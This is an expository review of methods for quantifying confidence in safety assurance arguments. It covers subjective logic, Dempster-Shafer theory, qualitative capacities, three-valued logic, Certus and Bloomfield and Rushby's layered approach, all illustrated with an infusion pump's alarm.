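Several methods avoid the ambiguity of a low belief figure by dividing whatever is not belief into disbelief, which requires evidence against the claim, and uncertainty, which doesn't. If the pump's test record goes missing, the assessor becomes more uncertain about whether the alarm works. If a nurse reports that the pump stopped without sounding its alarm, the assessor has a reason to disbelieve the claim that it works.

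### Opinions in subjective logic

Subjective logic, a calculus that Audun Jøsang developed, replaces the single figure with an "opinion". Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use it to calculate confidence throughout an argument. An opinion about a claim has four parts:

- Belief, b, is the weight in favour of the claim being true.
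- Disbelief, d, is the weight in favour of it being false.
- Uncertainty, u, is the weight that the assessor has not committed either way.
- The base rate, a, is the probability she would give the claim with no evidence at all, often 0.5.

The first three always add up to 1. To get back to a single number, we calculate the projected probability, which counts a share of the uncertainty as belief:

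projected probability = b + a × u

An assessor can form an opinion by counting, in the same way that Duan and colleagues convert counts of defeaters. If there are r observations in favour of the claim and s against it, then:

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

A number larger than 2 would make uncertainty shrink more slowly as observations accumulate. Eighteen successful tests of the alarm and no failures give an opinion of (0.9, 0, 0.1). With a base rate of 0.5, this projects to 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, which was the assessor's confidence before anyone raised a doubt.

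If D2 is true (the tests ran on older software) and removes all the support, the opinion becomes (0, 0, 1). If D1 is true (the silent stoppage), it becomes (0, 1, 0). When a defeater has a probability of 0.2, we average the opinions with and without it.

| What the assessor believes | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defeater applies | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
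| D2 has probability 0.2 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| D2 is certain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| D1 has probability 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| D1 is certain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These averages illustrate what the extra numbers add, but they aren't one of subjective logic's own operators. At a probability of 0.2, both defeaters reduce belief from 0.90 to 0.72. D2 moves the lost belief into uncertainty, so further tests could still raise belief to 1. D1 creates disbelief of 0.20, so belief can't rise above 0.80 unless somebody finds a reason to doubt the report of silence. A hospital could respond to the uncertainty by asking for new tests and to the disbelief by calling an engineer.

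The opinion's three numbers don't show whether investigating a doubt would help. If the assessor knows that D2 is true but thinks it removes only a fifth of the support, the opinion is again (0.72, 0, 0.28), even though there is no version number left to look up.

Opinions in subjective logic distinguish a question that nobody has investigated from one on which two thorough investigations disagree. Suppose one team finds 18 observations in favour of a claim and another finds 18 against it. Subjective logic combines independent evidence about the same claim by "cumulative fusion", which adds the counts. The resulting opinion is (0.47, 0.47, 0.05), whereas the opinion on an uninvestigated question is (0, 0, 1). Both project to 0.5, and a Bayesian network would show only that number.

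Counting observations can give a high degree of belief in a claim that one of those observations has refuted. If a nineteenth test of the alarm fails, the counts give (0.86, 0.05, 0.10), up to rounding, and a projected probability of about 0.90. But the claim is that the alarm sounds *whenever* flow stops, and one failure shows that this is false. The counts measure how often the alarm works, so they give a sensible degree of belief in a claim about the next stoppage, but not in a claim about every stoppage.

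An assessor could describe the alarm's success rate with a beta distribution, and a wide distribution would show that she has little evidence. Critics could therefore reasonably ask whether subjective logic adds anything to probability theory. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* acknowledges that ordinary probability can represent this uncertainty, but defends subjective logic as a more convenient notation that keeps the uncertainty visible at every claim and combines opinions with standard operators. That defence seems fair, but the method then depends heavily on whether its operators suit the argument.

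### Defeaters as challengers

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*, added defeaters to this calculus through two operators, the skeptical challenger and the refuting challenger. Both reduce belief in the challenged claim. The refuting challenger moves the lost belief into disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged, so it suits a defeater like D1, which provides specific evidence against the claim. The skeptical challenger suits a defeater like D2, which makes the assessor less sure without giving her a reason to think the alarm is broken.

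Suppose belief in the challenger determines what share of the claim's belief moves. If belief in D1 is 0.2, the refuting challenger moves 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18 to disbelief, and the alarm's opinion goes from (0.90, 0, 0.10) to (0.72, 0.18, 0.10). This is close to the average in the table, but the gap widens as belief in D1 grows. The operator never changes uncertainty, so even if D1 is certain, the opinion becomes (0, 0.90, 0.10), with a projected probability of 0.05. An assessor who has confirmed a silent stoppage should give the claim a probability of 0. A leftover probability like this makes more sense for a claim about a rate, which one bad result rarely settles.

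An uninvestigated defeater raises a more serious difficulty. The assessor knows nothing about it, so her opinion of it should be (0, 0, 1). If only belief in the defeater counts against the claim, the claim keeps all its support. In Assurance 2.0, by contrast, an uninvestigated defeater blocks the claim completely. A more cautious assessor could use the defeater's projected probability instead of its belief, so that an uninvestigated defeater would count for half.

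Herd's group later used the refuting challenger in a simulation of a driver-assistance function that detects traffic cones around roadworks. On test images, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Counting these as observations for and against a claim about the detector's performance gives an opinion of 0.956 belief, 0.043 disbelief and 0.001 uncertainty. The group then added some uncertainty by hand because it could not be sure how good the dataset was.

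This opinion again treats a success rate as a degree of belief. The counts give a belief of 0.956 that the detector performs well enough, whatever rate is required, but that belief should depend on the requirement. The detector found 95.7% of 2,440 cones, and with a sample that large, the true rate for similar images is very probably between 94.8% and 96.5%. An assessor should therefore be almost certain that the detector meets a requirement of 90% and almost certain that it fails a requirement of 99%.

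While the simulated car drives, a monitor checks video frames in groups of ten. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. The software first fuses the ten results with the existing opinion. It then applies the refuting challenger in proportion to the belief that the detector is violating its threshold. The researchers wanted driving without violations to raise confidence gradually and any violation to lower it immediately.

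To illustrate this double step, suppose the opinion about the detector starts at (0.95, 0, 0.05), equivalent to 38 good frames, and the next ten frames include two violations.

| Step | Calculation | Resulting opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 38 good, 0 bad | (0.95, 0, 0.05) |
| Fuse the ten new frames | 46 good, 2 bad | (0.92, 0.04, 0.04) |
| Apply the refuting challenger | Move 2/12 of 0.92 into disbelief | (0.77, 0.19, 0.04) |

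An ordinary update would stop after the second row. The third row is the opinion we would get from about 38 good frames and 10 bad ones, so each of the two violations counts nearly five times. About twenty clean groups would then have to pass before disbelief fell back to 0.04. The researchers describe their rule as deliberately non-Bayesian, and a manager may well want a safety monitor to overreact. But the resulting number is then partly an alarm signal and no longer a considered judgement of how probable the claim is. It would be clearer to keep the opinion about the detector separate from the rule for when to intervene.

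In the simulation, the opinions moved as intended. Disbelief rose in a segment with violations, belief rose in one without any, and a short night-time drive left some uncertainty because it had few frames. The calculation assumes that successive groups of frames are independent. This is doubtful for video, because a cone hidden behind another in one frame is usually still hidden in the next. Herd's group leaves this problem to future work.

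### Passing opinions up an argument

Herd and colleagues carry an opinion from a premise to a conclusion by attaching two further opinions to each step, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one about the conclusion if the premise is false. In their worked example, every true premise supports its conclusion with an opinion of (0.95, 0, 0.05), and every false premise makes its conclusion certainly false. At each step, belief in the conclusion is therefore 0.95 times belief in the premise, and disbelief stays the same.

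The example has three pieces of evidence. The top claim requires two subclaims. The first, that a hazard has been mitigated, has two independent branches of support, one of which has no evidence yet. The second holds if either of two mitigation measures works.

| Part of the argument | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the hazard subclaim | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Evidence for the first alternative measure | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
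| Evidence for the second alternative measure | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| The hazard subclaim | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 |
| The subclaim with alternatives | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The top claim | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The last row shows that the developers fall short of full belief mostly because evidence is missing. The small amount of disbelief comes from the two alternative measures. The empty branch under the hazard subclaim doesn't change the result, because fusing an opinion of (0, 0, 1) with another leaves the other unchanged. In the cruise-control network, by contrast, entering 0 for a missing inspection made the claim look false.

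Herd and colleagues also try the example with no evidence anywhere, and the top claim comes out at (0, 0, 1), as one would hope. A network of plain probabilities that started every claim at 0.5 would have put the top claim well below 0.5.

The improvement lasts only as long as people read the three numbers separately. In the earlier example of a tree with 64 claims at the bottom, each with a probability of 0.95, the top claim came to about 0.04. If each claim has the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1) instead, subjective logic's rule for "and" gives the top claim an opinion of about (0.04, 0, 0.96). This is far more informative than 0.04 alone because it shows that there is no disbelief. But the rule also multiplies the 64 base rates of 0.5, which gives practically zero, so the uncertainty adds almost nothing to the projected probability, which is still about 0.04. Anyone who compares only that figure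 with an acceptance threshold loses the distinction between disbelief and uncertainty.

Making every false premise falsify its conclusion is also questionable. Herd and colleagues call this choice conservative, and it never gives a claim too much credit, but it can overstate disbelief. For example, a silent alarm does not prove that a stoppage will go unnoticed, since a nurse may be in the room. An assessor who doesn't know how often nurses are there should enter uncertainty rather than disbelief. Herd and colleagues' method lets her do this by setting the second opinion of each pair to whatever she thinks is right.

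However, she has to set many opinions. This small example needs 13 about its steps, on top of those about the evidence, and all but one or so of the 13 repeat the same two sets of values. Herd and colleagues recommend basing the opinions on counts where data exist and on calibrated categories of expert judgement where they don't. They acknowledge that the work grows with the size of the argument and that fusing opinions is wrong when two results come from the same dataset. Disbelief and uncertainty are also easy to confuse. In one test of the example, they label an opinion of (0, 1, 0) "Full Uncertainty", although it represents total disbelief.

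### Dempster-Shafer methods

Subjective logic draws partly on a theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In this theory, an assessor divides a total weight, or "mass", of 1 among "the claim is true", "the claim is false" and "true or false", the last of which commits her to nothing. For a single claim, the result is an opinion without a base rate. It gives a range of probabilities, from the belief in the claim to its "plausibility", which is 1 minus the disbelief. For the alarm claim, the range is 0.72 to 1 when D2 has a probability of 0.2, and 0.72 to 0.80 when D1 does.

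An assessor can use this theory without recording disbelief. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) assumed that the claims at the bottom of a safety case cannot be false, so it fixed their disbelief at zero and divided each claim's mass between confidence and uncertainty. That model can represent D2 but not D1. It might be adequate for a finished case, whose developers should have dealt with any known counterevidence, but a reviewer who is still looking for problems needs somewhere to record them.

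Later methods ask experts for two judgements that correspond more closely to the three masses. In *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments*, an expert says whether she accepts a claim at the bottom of the argument and how confident she is in that decision. One simple way to convert the answers is to express both as numbers from 0 to 1, then split the confidence into mass for and mass against the claim according to the decision.

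| The expert's answer | Decision | Confidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable, and I'm fairly sure" | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "Unacceptable, and I'm fairly sure" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| "The evidence is evenly balanced, and I've seen all of it" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "I have no idea" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Experts probably find these questions easier than questions about link weights. A survey of safety experts preliminarily validated the framework, but a survey can show only whether experts find the results reasonable, not whether the results are correct.

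*Uncertainty Elicitation and Propagation in GSN Models of Assurance Cases* points out that few of these methods specify the logical relation between a premise and its conclusion, and that nobody can justify the formula connecting them without it. Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, therefore start by writing each relation in an argument as a logical expression. They use the experts' answers to assign masses to these expressions and to the premises, then derive the formula for the conclusion from them.

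The idea is easy to follow for a step with one premise. Let the premise be the alarm claim, and let the conclusion be "a stoppage never goes unnoticed". There are two rules to assess:

- If the alarm sounds whenever flow stops, no stoppage goes unnoticed.
- If the alarm sometimes stays silent, some stoppage goes unnoticed.

Suppose the assessor puts a mass of 0.9 on the first rule and leaves the rest uncommitted. She puts 0.3 on the second, because nurses look in often, and again leaves the rest uncommitted. With D1 at a probability of 0.2, her opinion about the alarm is (0.72, 0.20, 0.08). Belief in the conclusion requires the premise and the first rule to hold, so it is 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.65. Disbelief requires the premise to be false and the second rule to hold, so it is 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.06. The remaining 0.29 is uncertainty.

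This method handles a false premise better than either the three-valued rules or the Bayesian networks. The second rule does not follow from the first, and an assessor can avoid the fallacy of assuming that it does by giving the second rule no mass. Disbelief in the premise then becomes uncertainty about the conclusion, as in Assurance 2.0. If she knows that the alarm is the only protection, she can give the second rule a mass of 1, which passes the disbelief to the conclusion in full. With a noisy AND, she must choose a probability for the conclusion even when she has no idea what happens if the alarm fails.

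Arguments with several premises require more questions. Herd and colleagues describe a version of this approach that covers simple, conjunctive, disjunctive and hybrid arguments. Experts answer questions about how each premise bears on the conclusion by itself and how all the premises bear on it together. This is more precise than asking only about the combination, but it takes the experts more time, and Herd and colleagues prefer to attach a single pair of conditional opinions to the combined premises.

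Methods of this kind also need a rule for combining separate sources. *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* uses Dempster's rule of combination to derive its rules for aggregating confidence. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other. A product counts towards the result if the two masses agree or if one of them is uncommitted. If one mass is on "true" and the other on "false", they contradict each other, so the rule discards their product and scales up the remaining products to total 1.

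If the alarm's test record has masses of (0.9, 0, 0.1) and an incident log from the ward has masses of (0, 0.9, 0.1), the contradictory product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Discarding it leaves only 0.19 of the mass: 0.09 for "true", 0.09 for "false" and 0.01 uncommitted. Scaling up gives (0.47, 0.47, 0.05). Cumulative fusion gives the same answer, which is reasonable because it shows that the evidence is balanced rather than missing. But the result doesn't show that about four fifths of the original mass was contradictory, which strongly suggests that one of the two sources is wrong.

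The discarded conflict matters more if one source is slightly more certain. If the test record has masses of (0.99, 0, 0.01), the combined opinion is about (0.91, 0.08, 0.01), although the incident log still puts 0.9 on the alarm being defective. The record largely determines the result because it has a tenth of the log's uncertainty. Few experts could say whether their uncertainty is 0.1 or 0.01, yet that difference decides whether a safety engineer sees an even split or near certainty. A tool should at least display the amount of conflict beside the result and prompt someone to investigate when it is large.

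When sources agree, Dempster's rule also leaves much less uncertainty than cumulative fusion. Two independent sources that each give (0.9, 0, 0.1) combine to (0.99, 0, 0.01) under Dempster's rule, because the claim stays uncommitted only if both sources are. Cumulative fusion treats each source as 18 supporting observations and adds them, which gives only (0.95, 0, 0.05). Dempster's rule suits two witnesses who might each be irrelevant but are right if they are relevant, while cumulative fusion suits two samples from the same process. Published comparisons of belief figures mean little unless the assessors used the same rule.

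### Doing without the numbers

Experts usually express their judgements in words, and *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* argues that the numbers in these calculations are often a naive encoding of those words. If "fairly sure" becomes 0.75 for no particular reason, multiplying it by another such number doesn't give a meaningful result. Idmessaoud and colleagues therefore compare their numerical procedure with a purely qualitative one based on the theory of qualitative capacities.

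A qualitative capacity gives each possibility a level on an ordered scale, such as none, low, medium and high. These levels have no numerical size, so the theory takes the lower of two levels where the numerical method would multiply, and the higher where it would add. In the alarm step, if belief in the premise is high and belief in the first rule is medium, belief in the conclusion is medium. If disbelief in the premise is low and belief in the second rule is low, disbelief in the conclusion is low.

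The levels of belief and disbelief don't have to add up to a fixed total, so in the general theory a claim can have high levels of both. This makes it possible to keep the conflict between the test record and the incident log, and to distinguish it from ignorance, where there is no belief and no disbelief. A short scale of words avoids exaggerating what experts know, as numbers do, but it can't represent how evidence or doubts accumulate. Ten independent sources of medium strength still give only medium belief, and sixty-four subclaims with high belief give a parent with high belief even if each has a small and separate chance of being false.

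Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*, reduce the scale further, to true, false and uncertain. They object that a number doesn't show how somebody arrived at it. A figure of 0.9 may summarise a thousand tests or a hunch, and once it has passed through a few formulas nobody can tell. They allow a claim at the bottom of an argument to be true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, which requires all of the following:

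- The evidence points consistently in one direction, there is enough of it, and somebody has actively looked for counterevidence.
- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- Its source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or a trusted independent party has verified it.
- The methods follow recognised good practice, or qualified independent experts have judged them appropriate.

If the knowledge is weaker, the developers may still treat a claim as an assumption, provided they can enforce it or detect when it stops being true. Otherwise the claim is uncertain.

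Under their rule for an argument step, the parent claim takes the status of the supporting argument if the justification is true. If the justification is false or uncertain, the parent claim is uncertain, whatever the supporting argument shows. Rebutting and undercutting evidence therefore have different effects without anyone having to label them. D1 makes the alarm claim false because it belongs in the supporting argument, while D2 makes the claim uncertain because it belongs in the justification.

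Unlike Assurance 2.0, this rule lets "false" propagate from a parent claim's support to the parent itself. That is safe only if the justification shows that the parent can't be true without its support. Otherwise the inference is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The developers would have to show that the support is both sufficient and necessary for the parent, which most developers don't attempt in a safety argument.

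Hafver and colleagues apply the method to a tool that uses machine learning to find cracks in photographs. The top claim is that the tool finds cracks as well as human experts do when they inspect a structure up close. There is strong evidence that it matches experts who look at the same photographs, but experts might find more cracks on site. This unresolved defeater makes the justification, and therefore the top claim, uncertain. The developers can see from this verdict what to study next, and it doesn't imply that the tool is bad.

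They also show how to turn their rule into a calculation, with 0.5 standing for complete ignorance:

P(parent) = P(support) × P(justification) + 0.5 × (1 − P(justification))

If support for the alarm claim has a probability of 0.95 and D2 has a probability of 0.2, the justification has a probability of 0.8 and the result is 0.76 + 0.10 = 0.86. The earlier calculations used the same averaging formula, and the result equals the projected probability of (0.72, 0, 0.28). Hafver and colleagues warn against using the formula because the figures would suggest more precision than the knowledge can support. They believe that nobody should accept an argument with any remaining uncertainty, so they see little need to measure it. They have not yet tested the method on real cases, where this requirement would be hard to meet because, as with Assurance 2.0, some doubts cannot be closed.

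### Certus and vague degrees of belief

Certus is meant to keep degrees of belief without requiring exact numbers from experts. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, describes its current version as a mix of qualitative and quantitative assessment. An assessor can write, for example, "I have very high belief that this claim is true", and the software represents the phrase as a fuzzy set.

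We might decide, for example, that no value below 0.6 counts as "high", that every value from 0.8 upwards does, and that membership rises steadily in between. A value of 0.7 then belongs to "high" to a degree of 0.5. Because membership changes gradually, the assessor can use the word "high" without having to tell 0.78 from 0.80. Certus provides a standard set of membership functions and lets users define their own.

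The values underneath are not probabilities. Diemert uses two measures from possibility theory:

- The possibility of a claim is the degree to which it is compatible with what the assessor knows.
- The necessity of a claim is the degree to which what she knows rules out its being false. It equals 1 minus the possibility that the claim is false.

These measures separate a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. The following figures for the alarm are only illustrative.

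| What the assessor knows | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the alarm | 1 | 0 |
| The current software passed its tests | 1 | 0.9 |
| The tests ran on unrelated older software (D2) | 1 | 0 |
| A nurse may have seen a silent stoppage | 0.3 | 0 |
| The alarm stayed silent once (D1) | 0 | 0 |

In possibility theory, a claim must be fully possible before it can be necessary to any degree. Possibility and necessity can therefore share one scale, as in Diemert's presentation. The scale runs from impossible, through fully possible but not at all necessary, to fully necessary. The midpoint represents complete ignorance. D2 moves the alarm claim back towards the midpoint, and D1 moves it all the way to impossible.

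A single scale is easier to read than three numbers, but it shows conflicting evidence less clearly. In subjective logic, the alarm claim can have belief of 0.72 and disbelief of 0.20 at the same time. On the joint scale, one point cannot lie on both sides of the middle. If the tests went well but a nurse may have seen a silent stoppage, the assessor has to decide which evidence outweighs the other or use a fuzzy set that spreads across the middle. A vague judgement about a single piece of evidence would produce much the same set.

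In Certus, an argument's author writes an expression at each step to specify how belief passes from the claims and defeaters below to the claim above. Reviewers can read and challenge this rule directly, whereas the link weights of a Bayesian network are easy to overlook. Certus also includes ready-made expressions for the eliminative, deductive and strict readings of what a refuted defeater is worth.

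The choice among these readings limits how much support a team can gain by answering objections. A team that invents twenty trivial objections to its alarm and refutes them all gains no support on the deductive reading, but may gain some on the eliminative one. Two arguments with identical evidence can therefore lead to different levels of belief, so a reader has to check which reading each one uses before comparing them.

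One of the ready-made rules takes the minimum, so a claim is only as strong as its weakest support. Pollock also rated arguments by their weakest link, and possibility theory gives a reason for doing so. The claim "the alarm sounds and a nurse can hear it" is false if either half is false. In possibility theory, the possibility that at least one half is false is the larger of the possibilities that each half is false. The necessity of the whole claim is therefore the smaller of the two halves' necessities.

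The minimum avoids the sharp drop in value that multiplication causes in large arguments. Sixty-four claims with a necessity of 0.95 give a top claim of 0.95 instead of 0.04. The minimum also handles a shared cause well. If the same rig tested the alarm and the air detector, and each claim stands at 0.8, the minimum gives 0.8, which was the correct answer in the earlier example of a faulty rig. But if the 64 claims can fail independently, the risk that at least one is false is much larger than the risk for any one of them. For probabilities, the minimum is the highest value a conjunction can have, so reading the result as a probability of safety relies on the most optimistic assumption available.

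Certus can also make belief depend on whether evidence exists and on live data from a system in use. An assessor might specify in advance that belief in the pump's alarm drops to "very low" if any ward reports a silent stoppage. This rule is cruder than the gradual update for the cone detector, but everyone can see and debate it before the pump enters service.

Diemert sets out a ten-step method for using the language. The team first models how belief should pass through the argument and what supports the claims. It then sets the criteria for deployment, next adds and assesses the challenges, and then does the same with the evidence. This order makes it harder for developers to choose a threshold that their system has already met. In the remaining steps, the team takes the same approach to a system in operation by setting criteria for continued use, monitoring the system, and deciding how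 to respond.

His evaluation consists of several analyses and a case study, which he presents as support for the method's trustworthiness.

| Part of the evaluation | What Diemert examines |
|---|---|
| Propagation | How belief behaves as arguments become deeper or broader |
| Scalability | Whether the method can handle large arguments, with published Eliminative Argumentation cases as a guide to size |
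| Sensitivity | How the results of the ready-made rules respond to changes in their inputs |
| Expressivity | Whether the language can represent a range of argument fragments |
| Case study | An argument about a ventilator, gVent, with evidence and live indicators |

These checks are sensible, especially given the trouble that Bayesian networks have with large trees and arbitrary weights. A method would be useless in practice if its top figure collapsed with every added level or changed sharply after a tiny adjustment. But a stable rule can still be wrong. A formula that returned "high belief" for every argument would pass any test of stability, though it would fail a test of sensitivity. A formula that always took the maximum of the supporting claims would respond to its inputs and still accept a pump with a broken alarm.

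None of these properties shows whether two assessors examining the same test record will choose the same phrase, or whether claims with "very high belief" turn out to be true more often than claims with "high belief". The ventilator study can show that someone can apply the method to a realistic medical device, including data that change during use. To find out whether people interpret the phrases the same way, researchers would have to give the ventilator's evidence to several independent teams and compare their answers. Diemert proposes further validation of Certus as future work.

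## Combining a logical verdict with a numerical confidence

Pooling or averaging confidence across the parts of an argument can hide a broken part, as in the earlier case with 21 hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this by calculating confidence only after the argument has passed a logical check and every defeater has been dealt with.

### The order of assessment

In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby describe three layers of assessment. Assessors first check the logic, that is, whether the claims fit together and whether the evidence and reasoning behind each step are good enough. They then search for defeaters and either resolve them or accept them as residual doubts. Finally, they attach probabilities to the claims. Later passages of the report put the defeaters before the logic, with probabilities still last, but this makes little practical difference because any repair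 to the argument needs a fresh logical check. Their March 2026 revision keeps logic and the search for defeaters as the primary criteria.

They think other numerical methods give implausible results because those methods use a single calculation to determine whether an argument is sound, whether it survives objections and how strong it is. Logic is better than probability at showing whether an argument is sound. Once assessors know that an argument is sound, they can measure its strength with fairly simple arithmetic.

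This order prevents a high confidence figure from overriding an unresolved defeater. Under the three-valued rules, D2 (the doubt about the software version) leaves the alarm claim and everything above it unsupported, however good the rest of the case is. The developers can't appeal to the overall figure because it hasn't been calculated yet.

Probabilities are still useful after the logical check, because an argument can be indefeasible without being certain. For example, the evidence may be less conclusive than everybody thought. Assessors cannot use the logical check to show that one true claim is less certain than another. With probabilities, they can find weak spots, compare two arguments for the same claim and see whether the developers have focused their effort in the right places. Calculating the probabilities may also lead them to re-examine the logic. If the argument simply assumes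 that no more than two sensors will fail, they may decide that this assumption needs its own probability.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect numbers to be particularly useful for trading cost against confidence. DO-178C, the guidance for software in commercial aircraft, divides software into levels A to E according to the risk it poses. Assurance 2.0 requires a sound argument at every level but lets developers of less critical software gather less evidence, and a confidence figure helps them justify the size of that reduction.

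They also give a formula for the overall risk when the argument itself may be wrong:

R = P × R(argument right) + (1 − P) × R(argument wrong)

Suppose the pump would harm a patient in one stoppage in 100,000 if its safety argument is right, and in one in 100 if it is wrong. If P, the confidence in the argument, is 0.95, the overall risk is about 51 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Raising P to 0.99 cuts the risk to about 11 in 100,000. Keeping P at 0.95 and halving the risk that applies if the argument is right would cut the total by only about 1%. In this example, it is much better to spend money on more evidence than on a slightly better pump.

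Both words and numbers have misled people making important decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where decision makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers in effect raised a defeater when they expressed serious concerns about how the space shuttle's O-rings would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

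### Why the older formulas were abandoned

Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier reports describe two ways to propagate confidence up the argument tree. Let c be the confidence in a claim and d = 1 − c the doubt about it.

- Product of confidences: c(parent) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ
- Sum of doubts: d(parent) = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ, up to a maximum of 1

The product rule assumes that the subclaims are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule gives the lowest probability that all the subclaims could have of being true together, whether or not they are independent. In both rules, a sideclaim counts as another subclaim.

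Multiplying confidences and summing doubts both give very low confidence for tall trees. In a 2022 example from Bloomfield and Rushby, every step has three subclaims and a sideclaim, and everything at the bottom of the tree has a confidence of 0.99. The product is 0.96 after one step, 0.85 after two, just over 0.5 after three and less than 0.08 after four. The sum of doubts gives a confidence of zero after four steps.

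The rules also ignore the structure of the argument, since the top figure depends only on the figures at the bottom. For example, at the three most critical levels of DO-178C, developers compare the code with detailed low-level requirements, and those with the high-level requirements. At level D, they compare the code directly with the high-level requirements. The more careful argument has more evidence and therefore more numbers to multiply, so it scores lower unless confidence in the smaller steps is much higher. In 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors correct for this with an adjustment factor.

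By December 2025 they no longer recommended either rule for general use. They still suggest using both as supplementary warnings, because a single weak subclaim sharply lowers the result.

### Matching the formula to the argument

In Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method, a step has several subclaims because each rules out some of the scenarios in which the parent claim would be false. The method weights each scenario by its probability. Confidence in the parent claim depends on how much of the total weight the subclaims rule out together, and therefore on how much they overlap.

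Suppose the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, such as debugging code that should never run in service. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, we multiply the doubts to get 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence in the claim is 99.5%. The logical check still requires both subclaims to be true.

The result depends heavily on whether the subclaims are independent. Two independent subclaims at 49% give a confidence of 1 − 0.51 × 0.51, or 74%. If both rule out the same scenarios, confidence stays at 49%, and if they rule out entirely different ones, it rises to 98%. For the pair at 95% and 90%, complete overlap would give 95%, compared with 99.5% under independence. The difference is only 4.5 percentage points, but the doubt is ten times as large, at 5% rather than 0.5%.

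Multiplying doubts can also count the assessor's starting confidence twice. If she started at 50%, Bayes' theorem gives almost the same answer as Bloomfield and Rushby's formula. Odds of 19 to 1 from testing and 9 to 1 from static analysis combine to 171 to 1, or 99.4%. If she started at 80%, and testing alone would have raised her confidence to 95% and static analysis alone to 90%, both figures include her starting confidence. The two methods together then justify only about 97.7%. The formula works best when the figures reflect only the new evidence.

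Separate hazards call for a different formula, a weighted sum. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, Hazard 1 alone accounts for 60% of the risk, Hazard 2 alone for 30%, and everything else, including both at once, for 10%. Confidence in the corresponding subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%:

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905

They then multiply by 99% for the sideclaim that the list is complete and the cases don't overlap, which gives 89.6%.

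It is less clear what this figure measures. If the parent claim is that all the hazards are under control, its probability cannot exceed 80%, the confidence in its least certain part. The weighted sum would be the right probability for a claim about one hazardous event, chosen in proportion to the risk. It can also describe the share of the risk that the developers have dealt with. Both are useful, but a regulator who requires 90% confidence that a system is safe should not accept a weighted sum of 90.5% as meeting that requirement.

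Sometimes each subclaim depends on the one before. The seven-day claim about AI cyberattacks, for instance, needs detection, then an update to the safety case, then shutdown. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the three confidences, 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, to get 0.22, and consider the product exact here because each figure is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. For more complicated dependence, they recommend building a Bayesian network by hand for that step.

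They compare the formulas on three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Rule | When it applies | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All subclaims are needed and their dependence is unknown | 0.55 |
| Product of confidences | All subclaims are needed and they are independent | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | Each subclaim builds on the earlier ones (0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95) | 0.761 |
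| Average | The subclaims cover separate parts of equal weight | 0.85 |
| Weighted sum | The parts have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Largest confidence | One subclaim covers everything the others cover | 0.9 |
| Product of doubts | The subclaims give independent support to the same claim | 0.997 |

The same subclaim confidences can therefore give a combined confidence anywhere from 0.55 to 0.997, depending on the rule. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the choice of rule isn't arbitrary, because the meaning of the subclaims determines it. They also expect a sideclaim to justify the rule, which gives reviewers something specific to challenge. Still, a developer who wrongly describes two overlapping tests as diverse raises the combined confidence much more than one who slightly exaggerates a test result.

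### D2 as a sideclaim

In every kind of step, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by confidence in the sideclaim. They can also apply a factor for the inference itself. In one example, the subclaim has a confidence of 0.8, the sideclaim 0.9 and the inference 0.95, so the parent claim's confidence is 0.684.

The pump's developers can include D2 in this calculation by adding the sideclaim "the tests ran on the delivered version". Suppose confidence in the sideclaim is 0.8, and the tests would justify 0.95 confidence in the alarm claim if the sideclaim is true. Confidence in the alarm claim is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The sum of doubts is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, which gives a confidence of 0.75.

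The earlier calculation by total probability gave 0.86:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86

The product is the probability that the technicians tested the right version and the alarm works. It leaves out the second term, the probability that they tested the wrong version and the alarm works anyway.

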